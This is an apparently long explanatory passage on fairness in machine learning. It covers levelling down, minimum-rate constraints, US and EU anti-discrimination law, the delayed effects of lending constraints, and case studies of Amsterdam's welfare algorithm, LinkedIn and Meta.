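When a programme has limited places, one group's loss at least allows another to gain. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) object that many fairness methods level down, making one group worse off without benefiting another. They argue that the usual way of stating the problem encourages this. Developers ask for the smallest gap between groups with the least loss of accuracy, which doesn't distinguish between helping the group that is behind and harming the group that is ahead.

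Cancer screening is one of their examples. Suppose a model detects 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another. Detection rates of 90%, 80% or 70% in both groups would all satisfy equal opportunity, and software set to maximize accuracy will use whichever rate produces the fewest total mistakes. If that rate is 80%, 100 more people out of every 1,000 with cancer in the first group go undiagnosed. Missing their cancers doesn't help the model find cancers in the second group. The programme could have improved detection in the second group without reducing it in the first.

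Weerts and colleagues argue that whether an adjustment is justified depends on whether resources are limited. If an employer can hold only a fixed number of interviews, turning away one candidate makes room for another, and a candidate from a disadvantaged group may have the stronger claim because a wrong refusal harms them more. Disease detection has no such limit, so making the model worse for one group makes sense only to someone who values equality for its own sake.

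The example lender could be in either position. With 1,300 loans, equal opportunity brought both true positive rates to 82%. Suppose the lender could raise more money and lend to 132 more people in B. If a repaid loan earns it 1 and a default costs it 1, the options compare as follows.

| Rule | Loans in A | Loans in B | Creditworthy people approved in A | Creditworthy people approved in B | Defaults | Lender's profit |
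| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single threshold | 800 | 500 | 550 | 310 | 440 | 420 |
| Equal opportunity, 1,300 loans | 668 | 632 | 484 | 336 | 480 | 340 |
| At least 82% in each group | 800 | 632 | 550 | 336 | 546 | 340 |

The last two rules treat B identically and cost the lender the same. They differ only in whether 132 people in A, half of whom would repay, get a loan. If the lender can't fund more than 1,300 loans, refusing these people frees the money for the loans in B. If it can, the refusals help nobody and only make the two rates match.

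Reporting only the gap and the accuracy would hide this difference. Mittelstadt and colleagues find that research on fair machine learning generally doesn't include the measurements that would justify levelling down. At a minimum, the lender should publish how many applicants it approved and refused in each group before and after the change.

### Minimum rates instead of equal rates

The last rule in the table is what Mittelstadt and colleagues call a minimum rate constraint, the kind of rule they recommend. Each group's rate must reach a chosen level, and groups above that level can stay there. For example, a cancer programme might have to detect at least 85% of cancers in every group. This applies the sufficientarian pattern to rates. Since no group has to come down to another's level, a developer can't meet the constraint by making the model worse for the group that is ahead.

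The easiest way to raise a true positive rate is to lower the threshold, which also produces more false positives. Of the 132 additional loans in group B, 26 are repaid and 106 end in default. If a default hurts a borrower as much as a repaid loan helps, group B as a whole is worse off, even though its true positive rate has gone up.

Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, see this as a general danger, using the law's claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In their example, a disease more often has no symptoms in one group, so a model underestimates how common it is there. Forcing equal treatment rates would expose more people in that group to severe side effects, with no evidence about which of them are ill. A minimum rate of treatment or detection could cause the same harm. It would be better to set a minimum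 for people's average benefit, or to combine the minimum rate with a limit on false positives. If the scores are too poor to meet both requirements, the institution has to find better information or admit that it can't meet the standard.

Someone also has to choose the level of the floor. At 82%, a creditworthy applicant in B is still about 2.6 times as likely to be refused as one in A, compared with 3.6 times before. Raising the floor to A's present rate of 93.2% would remove the difference, but it would require about 360 more loans in B than the single threshold allowed, and roughly 290 of them would default. One way to defend a floor is to ask how often an institution may fail people with a good claim. Doctors can help answer that for cancer, but an acceptable rate of wrongful refusal is much less clear for consumer loans, and a lender left to choose might pick whatever rate it already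 achieves.

### Equality that benefits nobody

Derek Parfit, who named the levelling-down objection, directed it at the view that inequality is bad in itself. That view implies that if some people can see and others are blind, blinding the sighted would be in one way an improvement, even though it would help nobody. Parfit thought many people would find this absurd.

Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss the reply of pluralist egalitarians, who value equality as one good among several. A pluralist can accept that blinding everyone would be better in one respect and still call it terrible overall, because welfare matters too. The philosopher Larry Temkin, who defends this position, also questions the objection's premise that nothing can be worse in any respect unless it is worse for someone. Many people think it is bad for the wicked to flourish while the good suffer, even if changing this would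 benefit no one. If fairness between the wicked and the good can matter even when it benefits no one, equality might too.

The reply is coherent, but it gives a developer little reason to impose exact equality. An algorithm that treats equal rates as a hard constraint will equalize them no matter how much welfare is lost, which a pluralist would reject. A penalty that weighs the gap against other harms, or a tolerance that allows some gap, fits pluralism better. For missed cancers, the weight on equality would have to be very high to justify even a few additional deaths.

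Equality can also matter because of its effects. If people in B learn that the lender wrongly refuses them 3.6 times as often, they may reasonably feel that it takes less care over them, and some may stop applying. Equal treatment can reduce stigma and distrust. A rule that secures these benefits isn't levelling down in the full sense, even if nobody in B gets another loan, but someone who relies on them should look for evidence that they occur. Levelling down can also express contempt. In the 1960s the city of Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools rather than let Black and white residents share them, which made access equal without showing Black residents equal respect.

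On a different egalitarian view, an inequality is wrong because of how it arises. If the lender tested its model carefully on A but made no effort to test it on B, people in B can complain of neglect whatever the resulting rates. This view avoids Parfit's objection because it doesn't depend on equal rates being good in themselves. It also suggests a different remedy, since making the model worse for A does nothing about the neglect of B.

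### The institution or the applicants

The lender earns 420 under a single threshold and 340 under either rule with an 82% rate in B. Someone has to bear that loss of 80, the harm to additional defaulters and, under equal opportunity, the refusals in A.

The case for making the institution bear the burden of an adjustment is strongest when it helped cause the gap. A lender that kept faulty records, or could have bought better data cheaply, has no good reason to shift that burden to applicants. The hospital software that predicted costs instead of illness is a similar case, because its maker could reduce the bias by changing what the model predicted.

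If past exclusion by others caused the gap, the lender is no more to blame than the applicants in A. But the lender can spread a loss that a refused applicant bears alone. To recover its 80 under the minimum rate, it would need to earn about 9% more from each of the 886 repaid loans, assuming the higher charge drove nobody away or into default. Borrowers in both groups would then share the cost, including those in B whom the rule was meant to help. A Rawlsian, who looks first to a society's main institutions, might prefer public money, such as a government guarantee on some of the additional loans. A libertarian would say that nobody should force a private lender to pay for wrongs it didn't commit.

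Group averages hide how unevenly equal opportunity burdens applicants in A. All 132 who lose their loans have scores of 0.5, and no one with a score of 0.8 loses anything. If group A has benefited from past injustice, the whole burden of redress falls on its members with the weakest finances, who may have benefited least. When the number of places is fixed, as with interviews or hospital beds, some applicants have to lose out, and the strength of their competing claims has to decide who. A lender that can make more loans can't use a fixed limit to justify taking loans away from applicants in A.

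## Checking what the law allows

American law contains two ideas of discrimination, and a fairness constraint can satisfy one while violating the other. If the lender's adjustment leads it to refuse people in group A whom a single threshold would have approved, those people may have grounds to sue for discrimination, but if the lender leaves the gap alone, people in group B may have grounds instead.

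Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but harms one group more than others, without a good enough reason. Most of the case law comes from employment, under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Other statutes cover lending, but courts and regulators have borrowed heavily from the employment cases in applying them.

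The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). A power company required a high school diploma and a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black workers. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Court held that the lack of intent did not excuse the company.

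The ban on disparate treatment expresses the liberal ideal of one rule for all. The disparate impact doctrine is less egalitarian than it appears. In Griggs, the Court targeted "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers", and formal equality of opportunity already objects to requirements that are irrelevant to the job. An employer whose test predicts performance can usually keep it even if one group scores lower because its schools were worse, a result Rawls would call unjust.

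### Three steps and a rule of thumb

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, sets out the three steps of a claim:

1. The person suing shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

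For the first step, federal agencies adopted the four-fifths guideline, or 80 percent rule, in 1978. They generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80 percent of the highest group's rate. They can also act on a smaller gap if it is statistically and practically significant, or discount a larger one if it is based on few people. The guideline covers only employment, so the lender can use the same calculation, but the result does not have the same legal effect.

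| Rule | Approved in A | Approved in B | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single threshold | 80.0% | 50.0% | 0.625 |
| Equalized odds, 1,300 loans | 68.0% | 62.0% | 0.91 |
| Equal opportunity, 1,300 loans | 66.8% | 63.2% | 0.95 |
| At least 82% of creditworthy people in each group | 80.0% | 63.2% | 0.79 |

Under the last two rules, B gets the same 632 loans. The rule that also refuses 132 more people in A passes easily, while the one that leaves A's loans unchanged narrowly fails.

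Even balanced overall results are not a complete defence to a discrimination claim. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black candidates passed a written test at about 68% of the white rate, but the state then promoted enough of those who passed that Black candidates had the higher promotion rate overall. The Supreme Court still let Black candidates who had failed the test sue, because Title VII protects individuals. An employer that screens people out with a flawed score and balances the numbers afterwards is open to the same kind of claim.

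If B's applicants brought a claim of this kind against the lender, they could probably satisfy the first step. The lender would answer that its scores are accurate in both groups, which is a strong defence at the second step. The case would then depend on whether a better alternative exists.

### Whether separate thresholds are unlawful

In 1991, Congress prohibited employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cutoffs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban was a response to "race norming", in which public employment offices reported each person's percentile within their own racial group. Approving the top half of each group works the same way. Courts haven't settled whether a model's score counts as a "test", but a program that scores job applications seems close enough that employers should expect the ban to apply.

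Lending has no equivalent clause, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids treating applicants worse because of race or sex. Each of the 132 people in A who lose a loan under the equal opportunity rule can point to someone in B with the same score who got one, and the lender can explain the difference only by group membership. Since the best trade-offs all use separate thresholds, the most efficient way to close the gap is also among the hardest to defend in court.

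Deborah Hellman argues in a 2020 article that the law leaves more room for using race inside a model than many people assume. A feature such as frequent changes of address might predict default in one group but hardly at all in another. A model that includes group membership can weight the feature differently for each group and still hold everyone to the same final standard. This argument supports correcting inaccurate scores, such as those that overstate women's risk. It gives much less support to a lender that wants different thresholds for scores that are already accurate.

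The leading case on correcting a gap is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave written exams for fire department promotions. On the lieutenants' exam, about 32% of Black candidates and 58% of white candidates passed, a ratio of 0.54. The city feared a disparate-impact suit and threw out the results. A group of white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued, and won by five votes to four.

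The Court held that discarding the results because of their racial pattern was disparate treatment. To justify it, the city needed a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. Failing the four-fifths guideline was not enough, because the city would have lost only if the exam had been unrelated to the job or if it had refused an equally good alternative.

Joshua Kroll and colleagues warned in 2017 that *Ricci* could stop a firm from correcting an algorithm after finding a disparity. Pauline Kim disagreed, first in a reply that year and then in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022). The firefighters in *Ricci* had studied for months for an exam whose results the city discarded, but applicants have no right to any particular model. The majority in *Ricci* also accepted that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race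 have a fair opportunity. Kim concludes that many ways of removing bias from a model are not disparate treatment, so they need no special justification.

In *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), Jason Bent is more willing to call race-aware constraints affirmative action, and argues that some of them can survive both *Ricci* and the ban on adjusting test scores. That position has looked weaker since 2023, when the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard. Kim's argument has held up better, but it fits rebuilding a model more naturally than moving thresholds, because a lender has to look at each applicant's group to apply group thresholds, however early it sets them.

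### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Many models can predict about equally well but leave different gaps between groups. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black et al., 2024) argues that firms should therefore have a legal duty to search reasonably for a model with a smaller gap.

Suppose rent records let the lender split the 500 people in B who score 0.2 into 100 who score 0.6 and 400 who score 0.1, without changing anyone else's score. With the same threshold of 0.5 for everyone, the lender would approve 600 people in B instead of 500, and the ratio would rise to 0.75. Repaid loans would rise from 860 to 920 and defaults from 440 to 480. If a repaid loan earns 1 and a default costs 1, profit would rise from 420 to 440, before the cost of the records. Nobody in A would lose a loan, and the lender would not use anyone's group to decide. B's applicants could propose this kind of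 alternative at the third step.

Other searches leave some applicants worse off. Of two equally profitable models, one could approve 50 more people in group B and 50 fewer in group A than the other. A lender that picks that model to narrow the gap between the groups has chosen it for a group-based reason, even though the model applies the same formula to every applicant. Kim would reply that nobody was entitled to be judged by the other model.

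### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) that its disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. The office reasons that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, so employers who risk liability for statistical disparities alone will start making decisions because of race. It argues that the government may not pressure employers into discrimination that it couldn't practise itself. It also considers a neutral step taken to alter the racial balance to be intentional discrimination against the members of the group who are "balanced down". This reasoning would cover choosing between two equally profitable models for that purpose, and perhaps training constraints that never use an applicant's race at the moment of decision.

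The Office doesn't call for striking down the statute. It reads each of the three steps in the employer's favour:

- The person suing has to show that the particular practice, and not some outside factor, caused the disparity.
- The employer only has to show that the practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Background checks, aptitude tests and similar requirements count as job-related unless someone shows otherwise.
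- The person suing has to prove that the alternative would work just as well, including on cost. If that is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

The remaining test is a way to detect hidden intent. A lender judged by these standards would win easily at the second step, and any real doubt about the cost of collecting rent records would protect it at the third.

Parts of the opinion are hard to reconcile. If an employer refuses an equally good alternative with less impact, that suggests it meant to discriminate. But if it adopts the alternative *in order to* reduce the impact, it seems to discriminate against whoever loses by the change. It is safe only if it has another reason, such as profit.

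Federal agencies have long treated the Office's opinions as binding, but courts don't have to. Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion doesn't amend Title VII, and lawyers and labour economists quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) say it can't protect employers from private lawsuits or state enforcement. The opinion also doesn't address age discrimination. An executive order of April 2025 had already directed federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact, so the opinion may matter most as groundwork for asking the Supreme Court to reconsider *Griggs*.

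In October 2026 the commission voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on criminal records in hiring (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). It has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These are apparently the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

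The Center for Equal Opportunity, a conservative group, welcomed the opinion as a step towards judging individuals by character and ability, which closely matches the definition of formal equality of opportunity. The strongest objections to the opinion come from the statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, knowing that *Griggs* had imposed liability without a finding of intent. It also said it wanted to restore the meaning of business necessity from before *Wards Cove* (1989), a decision that had favoured employers. For the third step, it referred to the law as it stood on the day before that decision. The Office still cites *Wards Cove*, along with a plurality opinion from 1988, for its demanding version of that step. This reading is unconvincing as an account of what Congress intended, though it might persuade judges who think the Constitution requires it.

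A simpler reason for practitioners to be cautious is that a later administration could enforce the law differently. Stefanie Camfield, a lawyer who advises employers, told Bloomberg Government that courts are unlikely to hear disputes over many of today's decisions until after the present administration ends.

### Mobley v. Workday

Job applicants are already bringing disparate impact claims over screening software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers using Workday's tools and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours (BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC supported him early in the case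 and cited guidance that is no longer on its website.

The court rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claim proceed. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) reports that the court also accepted that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer delegates to it the job of rejecting or advancing candidates. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Judge Rita Lin allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in employment. Workday denies all the allegations and says its tools consider only qualifications.

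Another ruling that month allowed Workday to withhold its bias-testing data because attorney-client privilege protects it, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Privilege makes it safer for a company to test its own model, but it can also keep the results from the people best placed to use them.

In September the plaintiffs asked to sue on behalf of a much larger class. In November Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of these people, and that applicants reported the same outcomes from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. The plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data didn't include it. These disputes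 are all about the first step, whether a particular practice caused a disparity. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

### Credit rules and state laws

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't mention disparate impact by name, but regulators have applied it through Regulation B, which implements the act. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from the regulation and restricting the special credit programmes that lenders may run for disadvantaged groups. A lender should check the regulation's current text before relying on either the earlier rules or the proposed ones. Mortgages also fall under the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that disparate impact applies under that act, with safeguards, and no agency can overturn that ruling.

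States can act on their own. In July 2025, Massachusetts settled with the student lender Earnest for $2.5 million. The state alleged, among other things, that Earnest's model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average loan default rate of the college they had attended.

*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) describes several newer rules on hiring. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited uses of AI that have a discriminatory effect in employment decisions. Since October, employers in Connecticut can't defend themselves by blaming an automated tool, though the state's civil rights commission may take anti-bias testing into account. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before the old law's main duties had taken effect.

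New York City requires annual independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. The audits report ratios of selection rates, but the city sets no minimum ratio, so it requires disclosure without adopting a particular view of equality. A state audit published in December 2025 found the city's enforcement ineffective.

### The European Union

European Union law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. "Necessary" is a stricter test than the Office of Legal Counsel's, which accepts a practice that is merely convenient or helpful. The lender would have to explain why it couldn't predict repayment as well with a smaller gap, so it would have to look for a better model as part of its defence.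 Under American law, applicants have to prove that a better model exists.

The Court of Justice has also accepted that using a proxy can be direct discrimination. A Bulgarian electricity company placed its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, and at about head height elsewhere. In 2015 the Court said this could be direct discrimination if ethnic origin was the reason for the practice, even though the company treated everyone in the district alike. A lender that marked down a neighbourhood because of its residents' ethnicity couldn't defend itself by saying it never looked at any applicant's ethnicity.

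EU law permits positive action to achieve "full equality in practice", an aim closer to Rawls's view of equal opportunity than to careers open to talents. The EU Court of Justice has limited it in cases about public jobs. In *Kalanke* (1995) it rejected automatic preference for equally qualified women. In *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a preference that could give way to a male candidate's individual circumstances. In *Abrahamsson* (2000) it rejected a preference for less qualified candidates of the underrepresented sex.

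By analogy, a lender with 700 applicants who score 0.8 and money for 500 loans might be able to favour those in B, if it also considered individual circumstances. Approving people in B who score 0.2 while refusing people in A who score 0.5 looks much more like *Abrahamsson*. A private lender might also need support from national legislation, because the directives refer to measures taken by member states.

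Accuracy doesn't excuse different treatment either. In *Test-Achats* (2011) the Court ended the exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on statistics. A European lender that added sex to its model to fix the calibration of women's scores would probably face the same objection.

EU data protection law also complicates measuring gaps, because it restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion and health, though not on sex or age. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that score individuals' credit or screen job applicants, use such data to detect and correct bias if no other data would do. They have to protect the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Developers of high-risk systems also have to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but the Act prescribes no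 fairness criterion or maximum gap.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The discrimination directives already apply, so a European lender whose approval ratio is 0.625 needs to work out now how it would justify the gap.

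## Following the effects after deployment

A lawful rule that equalizes the chosen rate meets its fairness criterion when the lender applies it. Whether group B benefits depends on what happens to borrowers afterwards, which none of the five criteria measures. Repaying a loan makes it easier for a borrower to get another, and defaulting makes it harder.

### Loans that lower a borrower's standing

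Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, built a simple model of these effects. Each person has a credit score in points, called "standing" here to keep it apart from the lender's estimates between 0 and 1. A repaid loan raises standing, a default lowers it by more, and a refusal leaves it alone. Their simulation uses a gain of 75 points and a loss of 150, so a loan to someone who repays with probability s changes their standing on average by

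75 × s − 150 × (1 − s)

This is positive only if s is above two thirds. For the example lender's applicants, it is +30 points at a score of 0.8, −37.5 at 0.5 and −105 at 0.2.

Liu and colleagues plot a group's average change in standing against its selection rate. B's curve rises to 6 points when the lender approves only the 200 people who score 0.8. It returns to zero at a selection rate of 36% and reaches −5.25 at the present 50%, so the lender's ordinary rule already lowers B's average standing. (They prove that an unconstrained lender can't do this if a default, relative to a repaid loan, costs it more than it costs the borrower. Most real lenders probably meet that condition, but the example lender doesn't.)

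With 1,300 loans, demographic parity gives B 150 more loans, all to people who score 0.2. Thirty of them repay and 120 default. B's average change falls to −21 points, so by this measure the constraint hurts the group it was meant to help. A's average change rises from 3.75 to 9.4 points, because 150 people in A no longer get loans they had a 50% chance of defaulting on.

The result changes if the lender has less money. Suppose that, without a constraint, it would draw lots among the 700 people who score 0.8.

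| Loans available | B's average change without a constraint | B's average change under demographic parity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | +3.4 points | +6.0 points |
| 500 | +4.3 points | +4.1 points |
| 1,300 | −5.3 points | −21.0 points |

Parity helps B in the first row and makes almost no difference in the second.

Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 2003 credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered Black people's average score, while equal opportunity had about the same effect as maximizing profit. When a default cost ten times as much, the bank lent so cautiously that neither criterion lowered the average. This doesn't show that either criterion is better in general, since in other settings equal opportunity does harm and parity helps.

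The case for a constraint is stronger if the lender underestimates B's repayment rate. If faulty records left out repayments, and the 150 additional borrowers would really repay at a rate of 0.7, their loans would raise their standing by 7.5 points on average instead of lowering it by 105.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a lender that can forecast these effects could directly maximize the disadvantaged group's average credit standing, within a limit on lost profit. In B, that would mean lending only to the 200 people who score 0.8 and refusing 150 others who score 0.5 and would have repaid. This goal seems too narrow, because credit standing doesn't reflect the benefit of the car or training course that the loan paid for, and in the model a refusal does the applicant no harm.

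### When wider access pays off later

Liu and colleagues follow a single round of loans. In a second round, people who repaid the first time are better customers, and the lender can turn away those who defaulted. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask when these effects make a fairer policy better for one side without making it worse for the other. Their main condition concerns disadvantaged applicants on whom the lender would just break even. On average, these applicants must cost the lender less in the next round if they receive a loan now than if they are refused.

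In a simulation of 500,000 applicants based on the same credit data, a default cost the lender five times what a repaid loan earned. The fairness goal was to lower the refusal rate for the group refused most often. Lowering the threshold for Black applicants from about 655 points to about 580 improved the lender's results in the second round and meant that it refused fewer Black applicants. The threshold for white applicants hardly changed. When the goal was equal refusal rates, the lender also raised the threshold for white applicants and lost good customers, so it did best when it gave fairness no weight.

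The simulation assumes that a refusal lowers an applicant's score by 50 points, which favours lending. It also measures applicants' welfare by how often the lender refuses them, so someone who defaults and is then refused counts as no worse off than someone refused twice, despite the debt and the damaged record. But this objection doesn't apply to every additional loan. With these figures, the lender breaks even at a repayment chance of 5/6, while a borrower's standing stays the same on average at 2/3. Loans to people between those two points lose the lender a little money at first and help the borrowers on average.

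Wider access might also change how people behave, as in Penn and Patty's theorem on incentives. Liu and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Lily Hu and Yiling Chen that demographic parity in temporary jobs can lead to lasting equality in the permanent labour market. But Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury showed in 1993 that members of a group may have less reason to acquire skills if employers lower the standard for them. Both results are about models, and a lender cannot infer from them how its own applicants will respond.

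The constraint may also give the lender better data. The 150 additional loans let it see how people in B who score 0.2 repay, which it otherwise never would. If 30 of them have good rent records and 18 of those 30 repay, the lender has found people worth approving next time. But 120 of the 150 loans default, and the small random trial described earlier would give a rougher answer with a third as many defaults.

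Some evidence for this benefit comes from *Hiring as Exploration*, in which the economists Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman used a large firm's records to test a screening algorithm that favours applicants whose prospects are uncertain. The candidates it chose were more diverse than those the firm had picked for interview, and more likely to be hired. An algorithm that relied only on past patterns chose far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants.

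### Amsterdam's welfare check

Amsterdam tested a fairness constraint on real welfare applicants and published enough information for outsiders to check the results. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to decide which applications needed investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and they found nothing wrong in more than half of the applications they investigated. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases.

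The model used 15 features, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It learned from about 3,400 past investigations. A "positive" here is a flag for investigation, so a false positive is a wrongful flag. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these rates for the first version:

| Rate | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
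| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among people whose applications needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among people flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalize the second row, to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups. This doesn't equalize the false positive rates in the third row, because the groups differ in the share of applicants who needed no investigation. The table implies that this share was about 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch applicants. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of each group, a non-Dutch applicant who needed no investigation would still have had a 35% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one.

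To close the gap, the city reweighted the training data. Among applications that had needed investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to everyone else, and it did the reverse among the other applications. On past applications, this almost eliminated the difference in wrongful flags between the two groups. It also widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong, and raised the false positive rate for parents, a group the city hadn't checked for bias, relative to non-parents.

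In March 2022, a council representing benefit recipients asked the city to stop the project. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the council argued that the system was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed some variables that the council objected to, including age, and went ahead.

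Between April and August 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model. The bias was now reversed, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The journalists also found that the model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better than them at finding applications that needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A low threshold could explain the extra flags but not the reversed bias.

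The city gives a more favourable account on its research site, Openresearch.amsterdam. It says that the model seemed better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. An inconclusive result is plausible for a pilot of this size. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of women and 8.2% of men. The 95% interval for the gap would run from −1.0 to 4.6 percentage points, so a 22% relative difference could be due to chance.

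In November 2023 the alderman responsible stopped the pilot because the city couldn't rule out discrimination, and the city council agreed the following April. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants. Screening went back to caseworkers. In the city's own tests, they had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

### LinkedIn and Meta

LinkedIn re-ranks the candidates it shows to recruiters, using a method that Sahin Cem Geyik and two colleagues described in 2019. The method applies demographic parity among candidates who already meet the recruiter's requirements. For each search, it orders the results so that the gender mix at the top of the list roughly matches the mix among all of those candidates. If 40% of them are women, about 10 of the first 25 results will be women.

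LinkedIn tested the method by randomly assigning recruiters to the old or new ranking. The number of searches with representative results nearly tripled, and the number of messages that recruiters sent and candidates accepted didn't change detectably. The company then extended the method to all users of its recruiting tool. The experiment is good evidence about what recruiters saw, but an unchanged total of messages doesn't show whether more women got messages or jobs. The results are also several years old, and it is unclear whether the ranking still works the same way.

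Meta changed its advertising system under a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, which had sued over discrimination in the delivery of housing ads. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes the resulting Variance Reduction System, which compares the gender and estimated race of people who see a housing, job or credit ad with those of everyone the advertiser made eligible to see it. If men are overrepresented, the system changes its bids to show the ad to men more slowly or to women faster.

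*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested the system with real ads. The system reduced the differences between audiences but raised the cost of reaching each person, so a given budget reached fewer people. The settlement lets Meta meet its targets by levelling down or by applying the system only to small advertisers.

Another weakness is that the settlement counts views instead of people. Suppose 600 men each see an ad once and 200 women each see it three times. Both groups have 600 views, although the ad reached three times as many men. The evaluation also tested an alternative that showed ads to more people in every group at a lower cost per person, so the higher cost wasn't inevitable. The settlement was due to run until June 2026, and it is unclear whether Meta has kept the system since then.

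Amsterdam's comparison was less clean than LinkedIn's because the city compared a reweighted model's results on new applications with earlier results on old ones. The reweighting, a change in who applied, the threshold or chance could each have contributed to the reversal. Accounts differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center's article reports that they did, while Lighthouse Reports, part of the same investigation, writes that the model fully replaced them. The city could have run the original model in the background on the same applications and investigated a random sample of the people neither version flagged. Without such a comparison, a pilot can show that a gap persisted in use, but not what caused it or whether people would have fared better under the old process.

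### When reviewers undo a constraint

A constraint on a model's recommendations does not guarantee that final decisions will satisfy it if people can overrule the model. Under equal opportunity with 1,300 loans, the example lender approves 132 people in B who score 0.2. A loan officer who sees those low scores has a reason to refuse these people. If officers refused all of them and gave the loans to the people in A who score 0.5, they would exactly restore the single threshold and its unequal true positive rates, but the model's recommendations would still pass an audit.

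Reviewers can also apply a recommendation unevenly. In Kentucky, judges deciding on bail receive a risk score and a recommended default. The economist Alex Albright found that they overrode the default for moderate-risk defendants more often if the defendant was Black. Tom Sühr, Sophie Hilgard and Himabindu Lakkaraju (2021) tested rankings like LinkedIn's in simulated hiring tasks with profiles from a freelancing site. Fairer rankings generally led people to choose more candidates from the underrepresented group, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the job and the candidates.

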